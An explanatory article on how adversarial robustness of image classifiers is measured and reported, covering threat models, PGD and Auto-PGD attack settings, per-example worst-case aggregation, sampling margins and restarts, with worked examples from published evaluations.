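# How adversarial robustness results are reported: repeated trials, attack strength and gradient masking

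## What does a robustness number measure?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, and researchers usually report a model's result as one percentage, its robust accuracy. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described them as ordinary inputs plus a small, deliberately worst-case change, and showed that a change too faint to see could switch a network's answer.

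An attack can reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero. A 2020 edition of RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers by robustness, lists a normally trained network with a robust accuracy of 0.00% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The same network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly. Networks trained to resist attack do better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the results of 98 of them from the same ranking and got 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under attack. Both the 0.00% and the 53.44% mean little unless we know what the attacker was allowed to do.

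### The threat model

That statement is the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label or for one particular wrong label. The attacker's knowledge can range from the model's complete inner workings to only its answers. Capabilities are the changes the attacker may make to the input. For images, researchers nearly always express them as a maximum distance from the original image.

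A CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, making 3,072 values, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The ℓ∞ distance ("ell-infinity") between two images is the largest difference in any one of those values. The perturbation budget, ε, caps that distance. With ε = 8/255, the usual setting for CIFAR-10, the attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, each by at most 8 levels up or down, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The attack succeeds if the model gives any image within those limits a label other than "dog".

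The choice of 8 is a convention, but it has a rationale. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times as large, but the dog still looks like a dog. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that such distance limits match real attackers poorly. They defend the practice on the grounds that a model that fails under such a narrow set of changes will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one. But a model that withstands the narrow set may still fail under other changes, so 53% at 8/255 is no evidence about rotated photographs or a budget of 16/255.

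### A worst case that nobody can compute

With the threat model fixed, true robust accuracy has an exact definition. For a model *f* and *n* test images, where image *xᵢ* has the correct label *yᵢ*:

$$R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right]$$

Here δ is the change that the attacker adds, and the bracketed term equals 1 when the model still gives the right label and 0 when it does not. The minimum covers all permitted changes, so a single harmful δ sets an image's score to 0, even if all the others are harmless. Leaving the image alone (δ = 0) is also permitted, so an image that the model already gets wrong scores 0 too, and robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy.

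Robust accuracy and attack success rate often have different denominators. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) calculates robust accuracy over all evaluation images, as the formula does. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack works, and many evaluations attack only the images that the model initially labels correctly. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack succeeds on 36 of those. Robust accuracy is 54%, but the attack success rate is 36 out of 90, or 40%, so subtracting it from 100% gives 60% rather than the robust accuracy.

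Ordinary accuracy is easy to estimate by drawing some images and counting the errors. The minimum in the formula is much harder to estimate. Each of the dog's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels, which makes about 10^3780 permitted images, too many to check. Sampling them at random is close to useless, because it can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for and needs to find only once. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

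So researchers search for harmful changes with an algorithm, called an attack, and count the images that survive. The two possible results of a search carry very different weight. If the attack finds an image within the budget that the model mislabels, the matter is closed, since anyone can run the model on that image and see the error. If the attack finds nothing, perhaps no such image exists, or perhaps the search was poor. A failed attack proves nothing by itself. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one:

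$$R(f)\ \le\ R_{\text{measured}}(f, \text{attack})$$

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain how the error from an imperfect attack differs from ordinary measurement error. The loss on a random test set may be too high or too low but is right on average, whereas an imperfect attack always makes the model look more robust than it is. They call the gap between the true risk and the measured risk "obscurity", and more test data does not shrink it.

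The top of the CIFAR-10 ranking shows how a further attack can lower the bound. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists a model named MeanSparse at 75.28% under AutoAttack, its standard set of four attacks, but gives a "best known" figure of 73.10% because a further attack with an approximated gradient fooled the model on more images. The lower figure puts MeanSparse second, behind a model at 73.71%. Bunzel, who ranks by the AutoAttack figure alone, still names MeanSparse the most robust model, at 75.28%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to come with proofs of robustness, puts the record at 74% and labels it "robust (yet not certified)".

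Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines it as the share of images for which a verifier proves that no permitted change causes an error. For one network that reads handwritten digits, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so the true value lies within that 0.64-point range.

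### How an attack searches

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient of a quantity that rises as the model gets closer to an error. This quantity is usually the training loss, which for a classifier is typically the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss rises from about 0.1 at *p* = 0.9 to about 2.3 at *p* = 0.1.

The loss only approximates the attacker's goal, which is to make the model misclassify. Suppose the correct class is "dog". A model that gives "dog" 40% and spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes is right, with a loss of 0.92. A model that gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 55% is wrong, although its loss is only 0.80. Uesato and colleagues therefore minimize a margin instead, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others and is negative exactly when the model is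 wrong.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to climb. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference attack for the field. Its update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where *xᵗ* is the altered image after *t* updates, *L* the loss, θ the model's parameters, *y* the correct label and α the step size. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* holds one number per colour value, which tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. Π, the projection, returns the result to the permitted region *x* + *S* around the original image.

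In this example of a single step, ε = 8 and α = 2 levels, the settings Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Three of the dog's colour values were originally 120, 64 and 200, and earlier steps have changed them to 127, 58 and 200.

1. The attack computes the gradient at the current image. Suppose the three entries are 0.03, −0.4 and 0.001.
2. The sign function keeps only their directions: up, down, up. The second entry is 400 times the size of the third, and this makes no difference.
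3. Each value moves by 2 levels in its direction, to 129, 56 and 202.
4. The projection checks the limits. The first value may not exceed 128, so it goes back to 128; the other two are within bounds and stay.

The model then classifies the new image. If it still answers "dog", the attack computes a fresh gradient there and goes again.

Each such update is an iteration, and the number in a name like PGD-20 is the number of iterations. The step size α is how far each iteration moves the input, and it varies between evaluations. With α = 2 and ε = 8, the step is a quarter of the budget, while *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a tenth. A restart runs the attack again from another random point in the permitted region, in case the first run stopped at a poor local maximum of the loss.

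In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such attacks rarely reach.

The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, is the simplest case, and it is older than PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues take a single step from the original image and spend the whole budget on it:

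$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" motivates the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the small effects add up. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output shifts by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size would typically shift it by only about 0.017, some 55 times less, because most of the effects cancel out. For logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, FGSM finds the most damaging change possible within the limit ε. In the paper's test on handwritten 3s and 7s, which used a much larger ε of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network is only approximately linear, and only close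 to the original input, so FGSM's single long step may miss a damaging change that several short, corrected steps would find. Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using FGSM as the only test.

### Kinds of attack

White-box attacks, such as PGD and FGSM, use full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. Gradient-free attacks use only the model's outputs, for example by changing the image slightly in random directions and recording how the scores change. Transfer attacks compute changes to the image using another model, then test them on the target. Adaptive attacks are designed for the specific defence under test and may use any of these methods.

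Mądry and colleagues ran several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 network with the same perturbation budget, ε = 8/255.

| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 iterations | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 iterations | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 iterations | a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 iterations | a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

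All five attacked figures are valid upper bounds, but only the lowest is informative. Someone who tried only transfer attacks from an ordinary network would have reported 86.0% and concluded that the attacker achieves almost nothing. Loose use of the term "robust accuracy" makes this mistake easier. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), Mądry and colleagues popularised the term to mean accuracy under a PGD attack with a fixed number of steps. By that definition, 50.0% and 45.8% both count as this network's robust accuracy.

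The conjecture about PGD has held up fairly well for this network. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the released version, its reported robustness fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. The conjecture holds up much less well for models with gradient masking, where the gradients are useless to an attack even though harmful inputs still exist. This is why Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without adaptive attacks "fundamentally flawed".

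### Four things to repeat

A robustness figure always comes from many trials, and a paper may repeat four different things to get it.

- **Test inputs.** The evaluator attacks many images. Croce and Hein used the whole test set for CIFAR-10 but 1,000 images for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.
- **Attack attempts.** The evaluator attacks the same image again, from a new starting point or with a different algorithm.
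- **Random draws inside the defence.** Some defences draw fresh random numbers each time they process an image, so the same altered image may fool the model on one pass and fail on the next.
- **Training runs.** The researchers train the whole network again from another random seed, which gives a different network with a different robust accuracy.

Published tables do not always make clear which of these a number reflects. Croce and Hein report 45.56% with a standard deviation of 0.20 for one randomised defence. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 46.95 ± 0.54% for a network. Both results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The 0.20 is the spread over five evaluations of a single trained defence, each with different random numbers, while the 0.54 is the spread over three training seeds.

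## Which repeated trials should be averaged, and which call for the worst case?

How to summarise a repeated trial depends on who controls it. The attacker chooses the attack algorithm and the number of restarts. An attacker with a copy of the model can try everything in private and use only what worked, so an evaluator should count the best attack result on each image. The test images, which the attacker does not choose, are a sample of the images the model will be given in use, so an average over them estimates how often it will withstand attack there. A training run is one draw from a training procedure, so a claim about the procedure needs a summary of the distribution of robust accuracy across runs, such as a mean with a standard deviation, or a median. The attacker also cannot control random numbers inside a defence, which make each image's score a probability instead of a 0 or 1.

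Let *sᵣ*(*i*, *a*) be 1 if the network from training run *r* still labels image *i* correctly after attack *a*, and 0 if it does not. Each restart counts as a separate attack, and so does leaving the image alone. The robustness figure is then

$$\underset{r}{\operatorname{summary}}\ \left[\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ s_r(i,a)\ \right]$$

The innermost step is the per-example worst case, in which an image scores 1 only if every attack in the set 𝒜 failed on it. Nobody can compute the minimum over all permitted changes, so this step uses the minimum over the few changes that the attacks produced. The next step averages over images, and the last summarises the training runs. Carlini and colleagues recommend the two inner steps in this order, taking the minimum over attacks for each input and then the mean over inputs. They advise against the common alternative of averaging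 each attack's results over the whole data set and reporting the attacks separately.

The average over images measures how often an attacker succeeds on an image that someone else picked. But someone who wants to get one forbidden picture past a filter, and has thousands of suitable pictures, can choose the image as well as the attack and needs the filter to fail only once. A robust accuracy of 99% offers little protection against that attacker.

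### Ten images and three attacks

Suppose a model labels ten images correctly, and an evaluator runs three attacks on each.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| C | 8 | 90% |
| Per-example worst case | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The mean of the three accuracies is 66.7% and their median is 60%, but only images 9 and 10 survive all three attacks, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 20%. The mean is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the three attacks at random for each image and gives up if it fails. The lowest accuracy, 50%, applies to an attacker who has to use the same attack on all ten images. An attacker with a copy of the model can try all three attacks on every image.

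Attack C succeeds on only one image in ten, but that image, number 8, is one that neither A nor B can break. With A and B alone, the mean accuracy is 55% and the worst-case accuracy is 30%. Adding C raises the mean to 66.7% and lowers the worst case to 20%. A researcher who averages over attacks can therefore improve a defence's score by adding weak attacks to the test, whereas an extra attack can never raise the worst-case accuracy.

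The order of the steps matters in general, not only in this example. For any set of attacks on one network,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{a} s(i,a)\ \ \le\ \ \min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(i,a)\ \ \le\ \ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s(i,a)$$

The left term is the per-example worst case (20% in the example), the middle term is the accuracy under the strongest single attack (50%), and the right term is the mean over attacks (66.7%). The left-hand inequality holds because an image's lowest score over all attacks is never above its score under any one attack, and averaging over images preserves that order. The left and middle terms are equal only when one attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks.

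The summary over training runs has to come last, after robust accuracy has been computed for each network. Suppose the same code produces two networks, each with a robust accuracy of 50%, that fail on opposite halves of the test images. Taking the minimum for each image over runs as well as attacks would give a robust accuracy of 0%, even though an attacker faces only one of the networks and succeeds on half the images.

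### How much the order matters in practice

In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, Carlini (2018) told researchers to compare defences by their accuracy under the worst attack. If one defence does better against a weak attack such as FGSM and another does better against PGD, the second is the stronger defence. Averaging can reverse this ranking. A defence with 90% accuracy under FGSM and 30% under PGD averages 60%, while one with 60% and 50% averages 55%, even though it holds up better against PGD. Carlini has since marked that advice as out of date and refers readers to the joint 2019 paper, which recommends the per-example figure.

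Croce and Hein report the results of AutoAttack's four attacks alongside the combined score, so readers can calculate other summaries. One of their CIFAR-10 networks is a defence by Xiao and colleagues. Its accuracy is 39.99% and 32.34% under two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, 79.28% under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change, and 20.44% under Square Attack, which is gradient-free. The mean of the four is 43.0%, the median is 36.2%, and the per-example worst case is 18.50%. The network also labels 79.28% of unaltered images correctly, so FAB caused no additional errors, and including its result raises the mean.

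The drop from 20.44% to 18.50% comes from the 194 test images, out of 10,000, that Square Attack failed to break but at least one other attack broke. A gap that large is unusual. For 23 of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested under an ℓ∞ budget, the combined score is less than 0.7 points below the score for the strongest single attack, and the largest gap is 2.17 points. Carlini and colleagues concede that the two figures are often very close. Reporting the strongest single attack is therefore a tolerable shortcut, but only for an evaluator who has already run several, because the strongest attack varies between networks. Square Attack was the strongest against the defence by Xiao and colleagues but the weakest against the network by Mądry and colleagues, where accuracy was 53.10% under Square Attack and 44.28% under a version of PGD.

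If a model has no internal randomness, evaluators can keep the best of many attack attempts, because anyone can reproduce a success and failed attempts don't make it less of an error. With noisy measurements, keeping the best is normally bad statistical practice because the best result is partly due to luck. Evaluators of language models apply the same rule when they count a request as broken if any of many attempts at it succeeds.

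DEEPSEC, a platform that Ling and colleagues published in 2019 for comparing attacks and defences, is the best-documented case of misleading averages. It averaged results over both attacks and threat models: ℓ∞, ℓ2 (the ordinary straight-line distance between two images) and ℓ0 (the number of values changed). Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, explained that a reported robustness of 60% would describe an attacker who picks a threat model at random (ℓ∞ 50% of the time, ℓ2 45% and ℓ0 5%), picks a random attack of that kind, and fails with it 60% of the time. Carlini wrote that "no attacker would follow this protocol". The averages also ranked the defences wrongly. On CIFAR-10, a defence called NAT had DEEPSEC's highest average, although earlier attacks had already reduced NAT's accuracy below that of Mądry and colleagues' method under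 every distance measure.

A worst case over several distance measures would at least describe a possible attacker who may use any of them. Because this threat model is broader than the one most defences claim to withstand, the evaluator would have to state the difference when reporting the figure.

When the attack is being tested, for instance to choose which attack to run, the mean and spread over repeated attempts are the right numbers to report. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's own FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. DEEPSEC had published single figures without error bars. If two attacks both vary that much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 9.6 points, so even a 15-point lead could be chance. Carlini concludes that many of DEEPSEC's pairwise comparisons would not be statistically significant.

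### The median distance to an error

A median over images can be useful, although a median over attacks has no good interpretation. Some attacks have no fixed budget and search for the smallest change that causes an error. With a large enough change they always succeed, if only by turning the image into one of another class, so their 100% success rate is uninformative. For these attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance between each image and its adversarial example.

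Suppose the smallest harmful changes found for five images are 0, 3, 7, 9 and 40 levels of colour value. The 0 is for an image that the model already gets wrong. The median distance is 7 levels, but the mean is 11.8, larger than four of the five distances, because the 40 raises it. If the attack had found nothing for that last image, the mean would be undefined, while the median would still be 7. The same list gives a robust accuracy of 40% at a budget of 8 levels, because two of the five images need a change larger than 8.

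The attacker still chooses the attack, so the worst case stays on the inside here too:

$$\underset{i}{\operatorname{median}}\ \ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ d(i,a)$$

where *d*(*i*, *a*) is the size of the smallest harmful change that attack *a* finds for image *i*. A poor attack misses the nearest error and reports one further away, so a measured median distance is an upper bound, just as a measured robust accuracy is.

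The median distance is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) list the median distance and the robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1) for eight CIFAR-10 models. They used BIM, which is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image, to attack two networks trained on adversarial examples, PGD-AT and TRADES. PGD-AT has a median distance of 0.030, just under the budget, and an accuracy of 48.3%. TRADES has a median distance of 0.037 and an accuracy of 56.8%.

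Networks with the same accuracy can differ in median distance, and the reverse is also true. Under BIM, an ordinarily trained network and a defence called DeepDefense both have an accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255, but their median distances are 0.002 and 0.001, so errors lie about twice as far away on the ordinary network. A defence that compresses its input as a JPEG and an ensemble of networks called ADP have the same median distance, 0.008, but their accuracies are 3.2% and 12.2%. The median doesn't show how many images have distances far above it.

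Accuracy at a fixed budget and median distance can rank two models in opposite orders. Under a transfer attack called DIM, the ordinarily trained network has an accuracy of 73.3% at 8/255 and TRADES has 70.5%, but their median distances are 0.052 and 0.063, which put TRADES ahead. The ordinary network starts with higher accuracy on unaltered images, 92.6% against 84.9%, and loses it faster as the budget grows. This example is not evidence that the ordinary network is robust, since white-box BIM reduces its accuracy to zero. Dong and colleagues also had to use a different source network to attack TRADES, so the two models were not tested in quite the same way.

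Accuracy at a fixed ε is the better measure when the threat model gives a reason for that budget, because it shows how many images an attacker can break within it. Median distance is better when there is no clear reason to choose one budget, or when every model under comparison scores close to zero at the usual one. Dong and colleagues prefer that researchers publish the whole curve of accuracy against ε. With an attack that minimises distance, this takes almost no extra computation, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances and count how many exceed each ε. An attack with a fixed budget needs a binary search on each image to find the smallest budget that works.

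Their main argument for curves is that the curves of different defences cross. TRADES beats PGD-AT under white-box attack at ε = 0.05 but loses to it at 0.15. How much this matters depends on the attack budget, and it doesn't matter for an attacker limited to the usual 8 levels. A budget of 0.15 is about 38 levels, nearly five times as large, and Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable.

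### How precise is an average over test images?

Because the test images are a sample, their average has an ordinary sampling error. Each image scores 0 or 1 after the worst case over attacks. If *p* is the measured robust accuracy and *n* the number of images, the usual 95% margin is

$$\pm\,1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 50% accuracy, the margin is ±3.1 points for 1,000 images and ±1.0 point for 10,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many images. Dong and colleagues, like Croce and Hein, attack only 1,000 ImageNet images, so the ImageNet figures in both papers are much less precise than those for CIFAR-10. For example, the margin is ±2.8 points for one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein report at 27.6%.

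The margin applies to other images of the same kind, since the score on these 1,000 is exact for a network without internal randomness and a fixed attack result. The formula also assumes that the images are a fair sample, which may not hold if the evaluator selects which ones to count. DEEPSEC reported that a single-step attack called LLC had a success rate of 39% against one defence, while its iterative version, ILLC, had only 16.3%, which made the weaker attack look stronger. Carlini found that DEEPSEC had counted only images that already fooled an undefended model, which left 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore broke about 52 images and ILLC 163. Testing more images would not have fixed the comparison, because the two rates described different selections.

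Even when two defences face the same images, comparing their separate margins wastes information. Suppose that on the same 1,000 images defence X has a robust accuracy of 52% and defence Y 50%. Treating these as independent samples gives the difference of 2 points a margin of ±4.4, so it looks like noise. But images that both defences survive, or that both lose, cannot favour either one. Only the images on which they disagree count. If *b* images survive on X alone and *c* on Y alone, the difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of

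$$\pm\,\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

Suppose X alone survives on 40 images and Y alone on 20. The margin is then ±1.5 points, and X's lead of 2 points is probably real. If the defences were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 60 tosses split 40 to 20 or more unevenly only a little over 1% of the time. Now suppose X alone survives on 260 images and Y alone on 240, as would happen if their failures were unrelated. The margin is then ±4.4 points, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 40% of the time. Both cases produce the same published percentages, 52% and 50%, so a reader needs the result for each image to tell them apart, and few tables include those results.

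None of these margins covers the weakness of the attack. Write *R̂* for the measured robust accuracy, *Rₙ* for the true robust accuracy on the *n* test images, and *R* for the true value over all images of that kind. The total error has two parts:

$$\hat R - R\ =\ (\hat R - R_n)\ +\ (R_n - R)$$

The term *Rₙ* − *R* is the sampling error, the only part that the margins cover. The term *R̂* − *Rₙ* is what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity, here the share of test images with a harmful change that the attacks missed. Xiao and colleagues originally claimed a robust accuracy of 52.4% for their defence. On 10,000 images, the sampling margin would be ±1.0 point, which suggests a true value between 51.4% and 53.4%. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 18.50%, a drop of 33.9 points, or about 34 times that margin.

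## How do attack settings change the reported number?

An attack's settings partly determine how many harmful changes it misses. PGD has four main settings: the number of iterations, the step size, the number of restarts, and whether it aims for any wrong label or a particular one. If an evaluator sets any of them badly, the reported robust accuracy is too high, even when the code is correct.

Logit pairing, a family of defences, shows how much attack settings can change the reported number. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow trained networks to give similar logits (the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities) to paired images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) pairs an image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing (CLP) uses two unaltered images. A related method, logit squeezing (LSQ), penalises large logits. Within seven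 months, two groups had re-tested these defences using PGD with stronger settings, and most of the claimed robustness disappeared.

### Iterations

With too few iterations, PGD may not have time to get where it needs to go. A budget of ε lets each colour value lie anywhere in a range 2ε wide, and *n* iterations with step size α move a value by at most *n*α. The attack can therefore reach every permitted image from every starting point only if

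$$n\,\alpha\ \ge\ 2\varepsilon$$

With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, an attack can move a pixel value up to 14 levels in seven iterations, slightly less than the full 16-level range. Twenty iterations could cover 40 levels, more than enough to cross it. This extra distance explains at most part of the 4.2-point drop in accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured between 7 and 20 iterations, because extra iterations also let the attack adjust its direction as the gradient changes.

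Kannan and colleagues claimed an accuracy of 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) on ImageNet at ε = 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. Their evaluation code ran PGD for 20 iterations by default. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) raised this to 100, and accuracy fell significantly. They then ran their own PGD implementation for up to 1,000 iterations and got 0.6%. The attack generally needed more iterations on the ALP network than on an ordinary one, but with up to 1,000 it reduced the accuracy of both to roughly 0%.

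Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the 0.6% result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore applies to the published network, and nobody outside the original team could check how far the accuracy of the other models would have fallen.

More iterations reliably strengthen an attack only if the evaluator counts an error at any iteration. Suppose an altered image fools the model at iteration 12, but after further changes the model classifies it correctly at iteration 20. An evaluator who scores only the final image counts this as a failed attack, so a longer run can raise the measured accuracy. Checking every iteration adds almost no computation, since the attack already runs the model on each intermediate image to compute the gradient.

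### Step size

More iterations don't help if the steps are too large. Suppose a colour value is 120, the loss is highest at 122, and the step size is 4. The attack moves the value to 124, then back to 120, and repeats this for as long as it runs. A step size of 1 would reach 122 in two moves. But an attack with small steps tends to climb the nearest peak of the loss and stay there, even if there is a higher one elsewhere in the permitted region.

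Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 iterations on networks trained to resist attack, using seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest step sizes, and those did not give better final results. The number of iterations alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength. An attack reported as "PGD-1000" may have stopped improving long before the last iteration.

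No single step size suits every network either. The table gives the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein attacked at ε = 8/255. The defences are by Carmon and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, Mądry and colleagues, and Chan and colleagues. Every run used 100 iterations, five restarts and the cross-entropy loss, so only the step size differs between columns.

| Defence | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
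|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% |
| Zhang and Wang | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% |
| Chan and colleagues | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% |

Zhang and Wang's defence looks about 5 percentage points more robust than Carmon and colleagues' when the attack step size is ε/4, but almost 6 points less robust when it is 2ε. With a different loss, increasing the step size from ε/10 to 2ε reduced the accuracy of a network by Wang and Zhang from 61.40% to 38.23%.

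A step of 2ε is as wide as the whole permitted range, so it sends each colour value to an edge of that range. Croce and Hein compare this to a random search with some guidance from the gradient. They think it works better on a few defences because those defences make the loss hard to increase in the normal way, which is a form of gradient masking. It does worse than smaller steps on most other networks. The per-example worst case should therefore cover several step sizes as well as several attacks.

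### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that Croce and Hein built for AutoAttack, adjusts the step size as it runs. It starts with a step of 2ε to explore the permitted region and halves the step when progress stalls. It also adds momentum, so each update keeps part of the previous movement.

The attack decides whether to halve the step at fixed checkpoints. These come after a share *pⱼ* of the total iterations, with *p₀* = 0, *p₁* = 0.22 and

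$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\left(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\ 0.06\right)$$

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint.
2. The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

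After halving the step, the attack goes back to the image with the highest loss so far and continues from there. With ε = 8, a run might go like this:

- The first step size is 16 levels. The loss rises in 15 of the first 22 updates, short of the 16.5 that condition 1 requires, so the step drops to 8.
- The loss rises in 16 of the next 19 updates. That is more than 75%, so the step stays at 8.
- Over the next 16 updates, the loss rises three times, falls back on the fourth, and repeats. It has risen in exactly 75% of the updates, so condition 1 does not apply. But the attack is going in circles and has found no new highest loss, so condition 2 reduces the step to 4.

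The checkpoints scale with the length of the run. With 1,000 iterations, Auto-PGD explores for 220 before it first checks whether to reduce the step size. The evaluator therefore chooses only the number of iterations.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed versions of PGD on 43 networks. The fixed versions used the three step sizes above, each with and without momentum. All the attacks had 100 iterations and five restarts. The fixed version that most often did best used momentum and a step of ε/4, and the table gives the networks' average accuracy under this attack.

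| Loss that the attack maximises | Best fixed version | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| CW | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The CW loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The DLR loss divides that difference by another difference between class scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the loss.

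Auto-PGD's adaptive step size lowers average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points, depending on the loss, while switching the fixed-step attack from cross-entropy to CW loss lowers it by 4.4 points. Auto-PGD is more useful as protection against a badly chosen step size, since without tuning it comes close to or beats the best fixed step size on most networks. It can still do much worse than a fixed step size. On Zhang and Wang's defence with cross-entropy, it leaves accuracy at 62.03%, while plain PGD with a step of 2ε lowers it to 57.31%.

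### Restarts

Let *p* be the probability that one run of the attack, from a random starting point, breaks a given image. The run fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the runs are independent, all *r* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ʳ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If a single restart breaks an image with probability *p* = 0.1, at least one of ten restarts succeeds 65% of the time. With fifty restarts, the figure is 99.5%. At *p* = 0.001, a 95% chance of success takes about 3,000 restarts. Ten failed restarts don't rule out a *p* as high as 0.26, because an image with that *p* survives all ten about 5% of the time.

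For a single image and a network without internal randomness, runs are independent if each one draws a fresh random starting point and ignores the results of the others. If every run starts from the original image or reuses the same random seed, later runs repeat the first exactly. An attack that picks new starting points based on earlier results also breaks independence, although it can succeed sooner than the formula predicts.

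A further mistake is to put the average success rate over all images into the formula. Suppose one restart breaks 10% of the images. Perhaps *p* is 0.1 for every image, in which case fifty restarts will break 99.5% of them. But perhaps *p* is 0.2 for half the images and zero for the rest, and then no number of restarts will break more than 50%. The first restart looks the same in both cases. To predict robust accuracy after *r* restarts, the evaluator has to apply the formula to each image before averaging:

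$$R_r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^r$$

Here *pᵢ* is the success probability for image *i*. Accuracy falls quickly while there are easy images left, then slowly.

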